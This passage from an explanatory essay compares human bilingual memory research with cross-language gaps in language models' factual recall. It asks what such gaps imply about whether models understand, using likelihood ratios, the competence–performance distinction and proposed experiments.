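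The failure isn't decisive. Murre's divers were in a heated indoor pool 1.8 metres deep, which differs less from dry land than cold open water does. A television crew filmed them. They also did all four conditions in about an hour and a half, so they may have mixed up the lists. FORRT's *Context-Dependent Memory in Two Natural Environments*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt, so the evidence for a result that textbooks have taught for decades is one small experiment.

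### How much surroundings usually matter

Many other experiments have changed people's surroundings less dramatically, often by moving them from one room to another. Psychologists compare the results using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The divers' advantage of almost four words in the original experiment is about 0.9. *Effects of similarity on environmental context cueing* (Smith, Handy and colleagues, 2013) reports that a 2001 meta-analysis by Smith and Vela found an average of 0.28.

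Given how much the divers' scores varied, an effect of 0.28 would amount to little more than one word. A randomly chosen person tested in the original surroundings would outscore a randomly chosen person tested elsewhere about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if surroundings made no difference. Murre used only sixteen divers because the original effect was so large. If the true effect is closer to the average, an experiment of that size would often miss it.

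The effect may be smaller still outside the laboratory. Smith and colleagues cite several findings that students do no worse when they take an exam away from their usual classroom. *Context dependent memory in two learning environments* compares recall in a tutorial room and an operating theatre. Its fourteen participants averaged 12.96 in the room where they had learned the material and 13.50 in the other.

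Context can also have a very large effect if each memory has its own context. Smith and colleagues showed 99 students thirty words, each printed over a different five-second video of an everyday scene, such as a kitchen or a basketball game. The researchers replayed some of the videos while the students tried to recall the words. The students were most likely to recall a word if they saw its original video again. A different clip of the same scene also helped, but less. In an earlier, similar experiment, people recalled words more than five times as often when they saw the matching videos.

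A room where someone learned a whole list of words is a weaker cue than a video paired with a single word, because the room isn't tied to any particular word. Surroundings also matter less when a person has better cues. Simply Psychology's *Context Dependent Memory* reports that in 1980 the psychologists behind the divers experiment repeated it with a recognition test, and the effect disappeared. The divers could now see or hear the word itself, a much stronger cue than being underwater. Murre notes that more recent studies have found that context sometimes affects recognition too.

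A question provides both kinds of cue. Its language is like the room, because a bilingual person associates that language with thousands of memories. A name or an unusual phrase in the question is more like one of the videos.

### Life events in Russian and English

In language-dependent recall, people remember more, or remember different things, when the language of the question matches the language of learning. *Language-Dependent Memory* (Marian, 1999) introduces the idea with a story about a woman who had lived in the United States for more than ten years. When someone asked her in her native language for her apartment number, she gave the number of her old flat in her native country. She then corrected herself and explained that the old number had popped into her head because of the way the question was asked.

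Marian and Neisser (2000), in *Language-dependent recall of autobiographical memories*, asked Russian–English bilinguals to recall events from their lives in response to prompt words, and the results supported this idea. Marian's 1999 paper describes an experiment with the same design. The participants were 20 Cornell University students who had moved to the United States at an average age of 14 and were now about 22. Each gave one interview in Russian and one in English. In each interview, they heard eight words, such as "summer", "doctor" or "birthday", and described the first event that came to mind. Afterwards they reported which language the people around them had been speaking during each event.

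| Language spoken at the time of the event | Memories per person, Russian interview | Memories per person, English interview |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 5.15 | 2.85 |
| English | 1.30 | 3.35 |
| Both | 1.45 | 1.75 |

About 65 percent of the memories in the Russian interviews came from times when people were speaking Russian, compared with 36 percent in the English interviews. Greater overall strength in one language cannot explain this large difference, because interviews in each language brought up more memories from times when people were speaking that language.

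A second experiment, with 24 other students, separated the language of the conversation from the language of the prompt. In the Russian interview, for example, the interviewer spoke Russian but said half of the prompt words in English. The language of the conversation and the language of the prompt words both influenced which memories the students described. The language of a conversation can therefore act as a cue, even though many memories share it.

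These experiments measured which memory came to mind first. A student who described a birthday in Moscow when speaking Russian may have remembered American birthdays just as well. Some students may have thought a Russian story would suit a Russian-speaking listener better. Marian told them that the study was about storytelling in different languages, and none of them guessed that it was about memory. They were therefore probably not trying to produce the expected result, but they might still have adapted their stories to the listener.

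Other studies of life events have had mixed results. In 1977 Bugelski gave Spanish–English bilinguals the same prompt words in both languages. The English words brought up thoughts from childhood 13 percent of the time, and the Spanish words 45 percent. But in 1997 Schrauf and Rubin found no such difference among older Spanish-speaking immigrants. Their average age at the time of the remembered events was 39.8 for Spanish prompts and 40.6 for English. Marian points out that these people had used both languages for almost forty years since immigrating, so the date of an event gave little indication of which language they had been using.

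Asking people which language each memory is in avoids that problem. *Internal languages of retrieval* (2000) concludes that bilinguals store and recall certain personal memories in one language or the other, depending on the context in which the memories were formed, and that a memory's language stays the same over time. It distinguishes these from memories that consist of images or ideas and have no particular language.

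### Facts learned in one language

Tests of language models mostly cover facts, and there is less evidence on whether people's memory for facts depends on language. In 2006 Marian and Fausey taught bilinguals material from subjects such as history and chemistry, then tested them in the same language or the other one. People remembered more when the languages matched, although the effect depended on how well they knew each language. When they had learned the material in their native language, they also answered faster if the questions were in that language.

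Spelke and Tsivkin (2001) taught Russian–English bilinguals new arithmetic and new facts in each language and tested them in both. The bilinguals retrieved exact numbers, such as the precise answer to a sum or the date of an event, more efficiently in the language in which they had learned them. The language of the question made no difference for approximate numbers or for facts without numbers. A likely reason is that people store exact numbers partly as words in a particular language, but can judge rough quantities without words.

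Marian and Fausey found that people remembered ordinary facts better when tested in the language they had learned them in, but Spelke and Tsivkin found no such advantage. The two studies used different materials and tests, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

The effect of the question's language may also depend on how many answers are acceptable. In 2007, psychologists at Northwestern University tested general knowledge in 20 people who grew up speaking Mandarin and started learning English at about 11. Some questions had many right answers, such as naming four lakes or four famous actors. Others had two, one that the participants had probably learned in Mandarin and one in English. For example, when asked for a statue of someone with a raised arm looking into the distance, they could name the Statue of Liberty or a statue of Mao. The table shows how often they gave answers they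 had learned in each language.

| Type of question | Language in which they learned the answer | Asked in Mandarin (%) | Asked in English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many right answers | Mandarin | 76 | 45 |
| Many right answers | English | 16 | 41 |
| Two right answers | Mandarin | 72 | 49 |
| Two right answers | English | 28 | 51 |

These differences are large, but they don't reflect a failure of memory. Suppose a bilingual person is asked to name two lovers whose families disapproved, and answers "Romeo and Juliet" in English and "Liang Shanbo and Zhu Yingtai" in Mandarin. Both answers are correct, but a test that scored only whether they matched would count the person as inconsistent.

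The remaining questions had only one right answer, such as the capital of Illinois or of Sichuan province. Asking people in the language in which they had learned a fact had no statistically significant effect on accuracy. People took an average of 3.7 seconds to recall facts they had learned in Mandarin when asked in Mandarin, and 5.6 seconds when asked in English. This difference was significant in only one of two analyses.

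With 20 people and 16 questions of this type, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on accuracy. Still, its results suggest that language matters less when a question has only one right answer. The psychologists propose that people use the language of the question to help them choose among possible answers, a step they can skip when there is only one.

### Remembering less in a weaker language

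Bilingual people may also remember less in one language because they know it less well. This is different from language-dependent recall, in which people remember things better in whichever language they learned them.

Salig, Valdés Kroff and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinguals have better recall for code-switched information*, had 177 Spanish–English bilinguals listen to short stories and retell them. The probability of recalling a given detail was 0.57 for stories told entirely in English and 0.42 for those told entirely in Spanish. Most participants preferred English. Participants with larger vocabularies in either language tended to remember more of the stories told in that language, though the correlations were modest for both languages.

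Proficiency is therefore the most likely explanation for the gap. The participants could retell a story in either language, so some may have heard it in Spanish and retold it in English, and that mismatch could have contributed. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to assign the language of retelling and compare all four combinations, as in the divers experiment.

A change of language can even improve recall. Some of the stories switched from English to Spanish within a sentence, as bilingual people often do in conversation. Listeners recalled details from those sentences with a probability of 0.55, compared with 0.45 for the all-English sentences in the same stories. Salig and colleagues suggest that bilinguals have learned to treat a switch as a sign that something important is coming, and so pay more attention.

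The disadvantage of a weaker language may shrink or disappear when people know all the words. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Bilingual Proficiency Effects on Word Recall and Recognition*, had Chinese students learn 60 common words in either Chinese or English. They excluded from the analysis any English words whose meaning a student had found hard to recognise. Both groups did about equally well at recalling the words without cues. On a recognition test, the students who had learned the English words did better, even though English was their weaker language.

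One explanation is that the students had encountered the Chinese words so often that they had trouble telling whether a word seemed familiar from the experiment or from everyday life. The advantage for English remained when Wang and colleagues tested the students with pictures of the objects instead of the words. A person's weaker language is therefore not always worse for memory. It depends on what the test requires.

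### Shared meanings behind separate words

Memory errors provide some of the best evidence that bilingual people connect their languages through meaning. People who study a list containing the words "fountain", "bridge", "pool", "boat", "swim" and "fish" often remember seeing "water", although it wasn't on the list. The listed words all bring water to mind, and the person mistakes the thought for a memory of the word.

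*False memory in between-language conditions* (Beato, Suarez and colleagues, 2023) reviews six studies that tried this across languages. A Spanish–English bilingual might study the list in English and then see the Spanish word "agua" in the test. In one study, participants were supposed to accept any word that had been on the list in either language. Bilinguals living in the United States falsely accepted such words 87 percent of the time after studying the lists in English, their stronger language, and 80 percent of the time after studying them in Spanish. In a similar experiment, people in Spain who knew less English did so 48 percent of the time after Spanish lists and 39 percent after English ones.

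Nobody in these experiments had studied "agua" or "water", so the false memory must come from what the listed words mean or what people associate with them, not from a stored copy of either word. But people might have thought of "water" and then translated it, so the false memory doesn't prove that they went directly from the English words to a shared concept. Beato and colleagues think that people with a limited command of their second language often translate in this way.

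The language of the list still matters. When told to accept only words that had appeared in the same language, people in three of the studies made fewer of these errors across languages than within one. They evidently remembered something about the language as well as the meaning.

People can also form false memories of an event from reports in either of their languages. Dolgoarshinnaia and Martin-Luengo (2021), in *False Memories in Native and Foreign Languages*, showed 56 Russian–English bilinguals a silent video of a car robbery. The participants then read two witness reports, one in Russian, their native language, and one in English, each containing five false details. They were about as likely to remember a false detail as part of the video whichever language they had read it in, but they were better at identifying which details came from the English report than which came from the Russian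 one.

The usual explanation is that bilinguals have separate word forms for each language but share most of the concepts behind them. According to Beato and colleagues, the main models of bilingual memory differ in detail, but all include this shared system of concepts and stronger links between words and concepts in a person's first language. This would explain why false memories were usually more common after people studied a list in that language, since its words bring related ideas to mind more strongly.

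Bilingual people can use the same concepts in both languages and still recall different things depending on the language of the question. Someone who hears the question about the statue in Mandarin and later in English can understand it through the same concepts both times. But the Mandarin words are also linked to things the person learned while speaking Mandarin, which makes a statue of Mao more likely to come to mind, and the English words make the Statue of Liberty more likely in the same way. The person knows about both statues each time, so the difference in recall comes from the language of the question.

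## How much should a gap between languages change anyone's mind?

A gap between languages should usually change someone's mind only a little, because such a gap is likely whether or not the model understands. Suppose a model gives Kreeda Bharti's founding year correctly in Hindi and wrongly in Hebrew. A critic can say the model has only memorised Hindi sentences, while someone who thinks it understands can say it failed to recognise the organisation's name in Hebrew letters. Judging between them requires estimating how probable the result was on each view.

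### The calculation

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if the model understands, divided by its probability if the model only recombines word patterns. Multiplying the odds one held before the result by this ratio gives the odds one should hold afterwards:

odds after = odds before × P(result | understanding) / P(result | recombination)

Here "understanding" means having internal states that stand for things and guide answers, and "recombination" means having no such states. Real models may do some of both, but the table treats them as separate alternatives to keep the arithmetic simple. It starts from a 50 percent probability that a model understands. All the probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

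| Kind of fact | Result | Probability under understanding | Probability under recombination | Likelihood ratio | Belief in understanding afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented mainly in one language | Gap | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 46% |
| Documented in one language only | Equal recall in both | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4.0 | 80% |
| Well documented in both languages | Equal performance | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.13 | 53% |
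| Well documented in both languages | Gap | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 33% |

For the first row, 0.80 divided by 0.95 is 0.84. Odds of 0.84 to 1 equal a probability of 0.84 / 1.84, or 46 percent, so the gap has moved the belief by only 4 percentage points.

The 0.95 is easy to defend, because a model that can only rearrange Hindi sentences has almost nothing to work with when the question is in Hebrew. The 0.80 is harder to defend. Understanding a fact doesn't guarantee that a system can answer in every language, because it still has to recognise the name, find the fact and express the answer, and it could fail at any of these steps. Gaber and colleagues showed with their two copies of English that a gap can arise just from how a program numbers words, which has little to do with whether the model has a concept of a bicycle.

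Equal performance on well-known facts is also weak evidence, because a model could learn the capital of France separately from English and German text. A gap on such facts would be stronger evidence, provided the model could read both questions. A gap on the capital of France would therefore support the critics more than a gap on an organisation that only the Hindi Wikipedia covers.

The most informative result in the table, equal recall of a fact that appeared in only one language, is also unlikely on either view. With these numbers, a tester would see a gap 87.5 percent of the time and lower their belief by about 4 points, and would see equal recall 12.5 percent of the time and raise it by 30. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel out, as they must, because nobody should expect a test to raise or lower their belief on average.

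Many gaps add up to strong evidence only if they are independent. If ten independent gaps each had a ratio of 0.84, together they would lower the belief from 50 to 15 percent. But ten wrong answers in Hebrew may all come from the same difficulty with Hebrew spellings of foreign names. Once one gap has revealed that difficulty, the other nine are expected on both views, so they add very little evidence.

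Someone who disagrees with the conclusion can change the numbers. If a model that understands had a 0.2 probability of showing a gap, instead of 0.8, the same result would lower the belief that the model understands from 50 to 17 percent. Ohmer and colleagues reason in roughly this way when they treat consistency as a necessary criterion for grasping meaning. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how often a system that understands would give different answers in different languages, and evidence about people is directly relevant to that question.

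### Other routes to the same answer

Equal recall is strong evidence only if the model had no easier way to get the answer. The model could have learned the fact separately in each language or, as Oji and colleagues point out, worked out the answer from shallow cues. For example, a model can often choose the right birthplace for someone with an Italian surname by picking the Italian city.

Names that look the same in both languages also weaken the evidence. A model that had stored a Spanish sentence as a pattern of tokens might complete much of that pattern when the same name appears in an Indonesian question. Suppose this raises the probability of equal recall from 0.05 to 0.2 under recombination, and from 0.2 to 0.4 under understanding. The likelihood ratio then falls from 4 to 2, and the belief rises to 67 percent instead of 80.

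Translations in the training text weaken the result further. If the text contains the fact in both languages, the model never had to transfer it. If it contains only translations of the individual words, the model still had to combine them with the fact, but a critic could argue that it did so by swapping words without knowing what they stood for. A convincing test would therefore use words whose spellings are unrelated in the two languages, keep translations of the fact out of the training text, and check whether the model can give both the fact and something that follows from it.

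### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying knowledge, from performance, what a person or system does on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people who compare humans with machines need this distinction too. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". But someone who speaks only English can't follow a sentence in Mandarin because they don't know the language. A model's wrong answer in Swahili could be either kind of failure.

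One way to find out is to remove the suspected obstacle and test again. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists showed them objects that either rested on a surface or floated in the air, the babies stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees can't produce English speech sounds, so researchers raised one, called Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

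Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence to language models in only one direction, readily doubting that a success shows competence but often accepting a failure as proof that competence is missing. One of their counterexamples is a bilingual child who does badly on a vocabulary test because words from the other language interfere.

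The way a tester asks a question can have a similar effect on a model. A tester can ask the model which is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or can check directly which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) found that more demanding methods, such as asking the model, gave lower scores on several kinds of task. The difference was largest for small models and those with less training data. If the same is true of languages in which a model has read little text, a demanding test would exaggerate the gap between those languages and English. GPT-3.5's trouble with German instructions is consistent with this.

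Millière and Rathkopf also warn against holding models to standards that people would fail. In one study, people did better than language models at making verbs agree with their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a related bias, in which researchers expect near-perfect scores from a machine but excuse human mistakes as slips. Demanding that a model give the same answer in every language can be an example of this bias.

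If defenders of a model could use these warnings to blame every failure on performance, no result could count against its competence. Firestone avoids this problem by including a failure that remained after the checks. Nine image-recognition networks scored at or near chance when they had to judge whether two shapes were the same, which people find easy. Limited visual acuity couldn't explain the failure, and neither could the choice of labels, since there were only two. Someone who blames a gap between languages on an obstacle should likewise name the obstacle and show that the model answers correctly once it is removed.

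### What the comparison with people shows

An answer that changes with the language doesn't prove a lack of understanding, because bilingual people's answers change too. The students who recalled different events in Russian and English understood both languages, as did the people who thought of Mao's statue in Mandarin and the Statue of Liberty in English. So in the calculation, the probability of seeing a gap if the model does understand can't be close to zero.

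The human studies weaken an argument against understanding in models, but they don't show that models understand. Two pupils in a French lesson may both fail to name a country's capital, one because she has forgotten the French word and the other because he never learned any geography. As Firestone points out, people and machines can also behave alike for different underlying reasons. A lapse of memory hardly affects our opinion of whether a person understands, because we have plenty of other evidence that people do, but whether models understand is still in dispute.

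Questions in a test like *ECLeKTic* have a single right answer, so the experiment in *Language-switching and retrieval-based learning* (Wußing, Grabner and colleagues, 2023) is a closer parallel than most of those studies. In it, 117 adults, most of them university students, learned 20 terms from logic and mathematics, such as "surjective" and "tautology", by reading short texts in German. One group worked in German throughout. A second switched to English for the final tests a week later. A third switched to English straight after the first reading, for both the practice and the final tests.

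A week later, the group that stayed in German recalled an average of 7.0 terms, compared with 4.9 for the two groups that switched. Most of the drop was in the group that switched early. The drop for people who switched only for the final tests was small (d = 0.32) and not statistically significant. On a practice test in the first session, people who had just switched to English filled in 23 percent of the missing terms, compared with 45 percent for those still working in German.

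Wußing and colleagues also asked participants whether 20 statements that applied the concepts were true. People who had stayed in German got 14.0 right and the others got 13.3, but the difference was not significant. The others had more trouble recalling the terms than using the ideas, as one would expect if they had lost access to words rather than understanding. However, guessing alone would get 10 right on average, so the test could easily have missed a modest loss of understanding.

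The experiment has two weaknesses as a comparison. Wußing and colleagues chose terms that look alike in German and English, which probably made switching easier. And nobody learned the terms in English, so the effect of changing languages is mixed up with the effect of using a weaker one. That matters because, according to *Language switching may facilitate the processing of negative responses*, earlier research found that switching reduced performance less when people learned something in their second language and recalled it in their first. The evidence is firmer for arithmetic. *Number transcoding in bilinguals* reports that a study of pupils in German–French schooling replicated Spelke and Tsivkin's finding that people do worse in the language they haven't practised in.

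### How alike are the lapses?

Researchers could help show whether people and models fail in the same way by comparing how large the effect is, whether a hint restores the answer, whether the subject notices when two answers conflict, and whether the subject can immediately use a fact newly learned in one language in the other.

The sizes of the gaps don't consistently favour either side. A week after learning the terms, the people who had switched languages recalled about 70 percent as many as those who hadn't. In the mid-2026 tests by Bajpai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash was about 88 percent as accurate in other languages as in the language of the original article, but its training data may have included some of those facts in several languages. When Gaber and colleagues controlled their models' training data, documents in the other language helped very little. They contrast this with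 human multilinguals, but they didn't test any people, and nobody has measured in the same way how much a single exposure helps people.

Hints often help models, even when the language doesn't change. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original article up to the point where the answer appeared. To test whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the article, two about where Oasis played its first gig and two about which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

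GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but they failed to recall 25 to 33 percent without reasoning first. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts that a model couldn't recall directly. Calderon and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. Their scoring exaggerates the difference between storage and recall, because a model had to pass only one of two storage tests but answer all four recall questions correctly. Still, the models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but equally well on both when they had to recognise it among several options.

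The best way to help a model answer a question in another language may be to have it reason in a language other than the question's. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* compares several ways of doing this. When models first identified a fact's probable source and then chose a language to reason in, their accuracy on *ECLeKTic* rose by 15 percentage points. Reasoning in the language of the question raised it by only 6, so extra thinking alone doesn't explain the improvement. Letting the model choose the language worked slightly better than giving it the language of the original article (53.1 percent against 51.0).

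These recoveries show that the answer was in the weights. They are weaker evidence that the model understood it, because a system that had memorised Japanese sentences would also do better when a hint led it back to Japanese. The storage test used by Calderon and colleagues has the same limitation, since completing an article is close to reciting it. Recovery would be stronger evidence of understanding if the hint described the subject in words that never appeared near the fact in the training data.

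There is hardly any evidence on whether people and models detect conflicts between their answers equally well. The woman in Marian's story who gave her old apartment number corrected herself at once, but that is one anecdote. The chatbots that Mizumoto and colleagues tested in 2024 revised conflicting answers, but not consistently. A model asked in two separate conversations can't detect a conflict, because its first answer isn't in its input when it gives the second. A fair test would show people and models both of their answers and ask which one they stand by and why.

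### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

A model can use a fact in another language much more easily when the fact is in its prompt. In *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave models an English passage and a question answerable by copying a few words from it. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely its words matched the correct answer. GPT-4o averaged 83.3 on questions in English and 78.8 on questions in eleven other languages. DeepSeek-V3's score in the other languages was 96 percent of its English score.

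*Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models* (2025) reports that after extra training on invented facts in English, GPT-4o-mini answered 97 percent of English questions about them correctly, but its accuracy fell sharply in other languages. Models did better when the researchers put the new facts in the prompt than when the facts had to come from the weights.

This weakness also appears outside translation. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on statements like "B's mother is A" that can't identify A's son. Models generally drew such conclusions better when the training statements were in the prompt. Adding those conclusions to the training text then improved what models learned from it. A gap between languages may therefore be one case of a broader limitation, in which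 a model can use what it has learned only in ways that resemble how it learned it.

A critic can fairly say that stored word patterns would be expected to behave this way. But the same model can often work out from a prompt who someone's son is, so it has the concept of a son and lacks only a flexible record of this particular family. Whether a model can handle an idea is a separate question from whether it has stored a given fact in a form it can use with that idea. Gaps in factual recall are mostly evidence about how facts are stored.

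The distinction also affects which human test is the right comparison. A model with the passage in its prompt is like a person with the page open, while a model relying on its weights is more like a person remembering the page a week later. Everyday experience suggests that bilingual people can hear a shop's closing time in one language and repeat it in the other an hour later. A model can do this too while the conversation is in its prompt. But the results from Wußing and colleagues suggest that people also lose something between languages when a fact has to come from long-term memory.

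### Experiments that could tell the difference

A better experiment is one where understanding and recombination predict different results. The table gives five designs.

| Design | Prediction if the model understands | Prediction if it only recombines |
|---|---|---|
| Teach invented facts in one language only | It can sometimes state the facts, and draw conclusions from them, in the other language | It can use the facts only in the language of the text |
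| Compare wrong answers | An arbitrary mistake learned in one language turns up in the other | Mistakes match only where wording or tempting options explain it |
| Give hints that don't contain the answer | A description in new words restores the answer | Only hints close to the original wording help |
| Edit an internal state | Answers change in both languages, along with anything that follows from them | Only phrases close to the edited one change |
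| Give bilingual people the same items | Gaps depend on the kind of fact, much as they do for people | Gaps follow spelling, tokens and the amount of text |

Invented facts let a tester control what the model has read, but a failure to transfer them from one language to another is hard to interpret. A model might have a good concept of a bicycle in English and another, unconnected one in Arabic. It would then understand both languages by the working definition and still transfer nothing. This design is therefore most useful when transfer succeeds. A tester should include questions that need an inference. For example, if a model has read in Arabic that a company sells bicycles, the tester could ask it in English whether the company's products have pedals.

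Matching wrong answers in two languages can be evidence that a model draws on the same source in both. Hupkes and Bogoychev considered comparing all their models' answers for this reason, but judged it impractical because a program would have to decide whether two free-form answers in different languages meant the same thing. Multiple-choice questions avoid that problem. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) compares how a model ranks all the options in each language, which can show that the rankings are nearly the same even when the top answers differ.

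A tester also has to allow for accuracy. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* does this with a formula in which s is the group a pair of answers belongs to (both right, one right or both wrong). The formula gives the consistency one would expect if a new method changed only the number of pairs in each group:

expected consistency = Σ P_old(consistent | s) × P_new(s)

Exploring a question through several languages made the answers about 6 points more consistent than higher accuracy alone would explain. But shared mistakes can come from a shared shortcut, such as picking the most famous name. To rule that out, researchers could plant a false, unmemorable detail in the training text of one language and check whether it appears in the model's answers in the other.

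Editing internal states is the most direct of the five designs. A researcher could change the state that carries Kreeda Bharti's founding year while the model reads a Hindi question, then make the same change while it reads a Hebrew one. If the state stands for the year, the edit should also change the model's answer to how old the organisation was in 2020. Millière and Rathkopf also recommend looking inside the model to find out whether something is preventing it from showing its competence.

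Firestone suggests three ways to make the comparison with people fair. One is to give machines human limits. A person in an experiment reads a text a few times, so a model shouldn't get a thousand documents about the same fact. Another is to give people a machine's limits. When people had to choose from the same kind of labels as image-recognition programs, they tended to agree with choices that had seemed bizarre, such as labelling a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". In a language test, people would have to give one short answer, with no chance to explain that they knew the word in Russian.

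The remaining suggestion is to adapt the task to each participant when identical conditions would be unfair. Researchers could first choose facts that people and models recall equally well in the language of learning, and then change the language. The experiment would need all four combinations of learning and test language, and a mix of names that look alike in both languages and names that don't. It could also compare exact numbers with other facts, as Spelke and Tsivkin did. If a model's gaps matched the pattern they found in people, after allowing for spelling and tokens, its memory would resemble human memory in a way there is no particular reason to expect from recombination. The cause could still be different, so researchers would also need to edit the model's states for the same facts.
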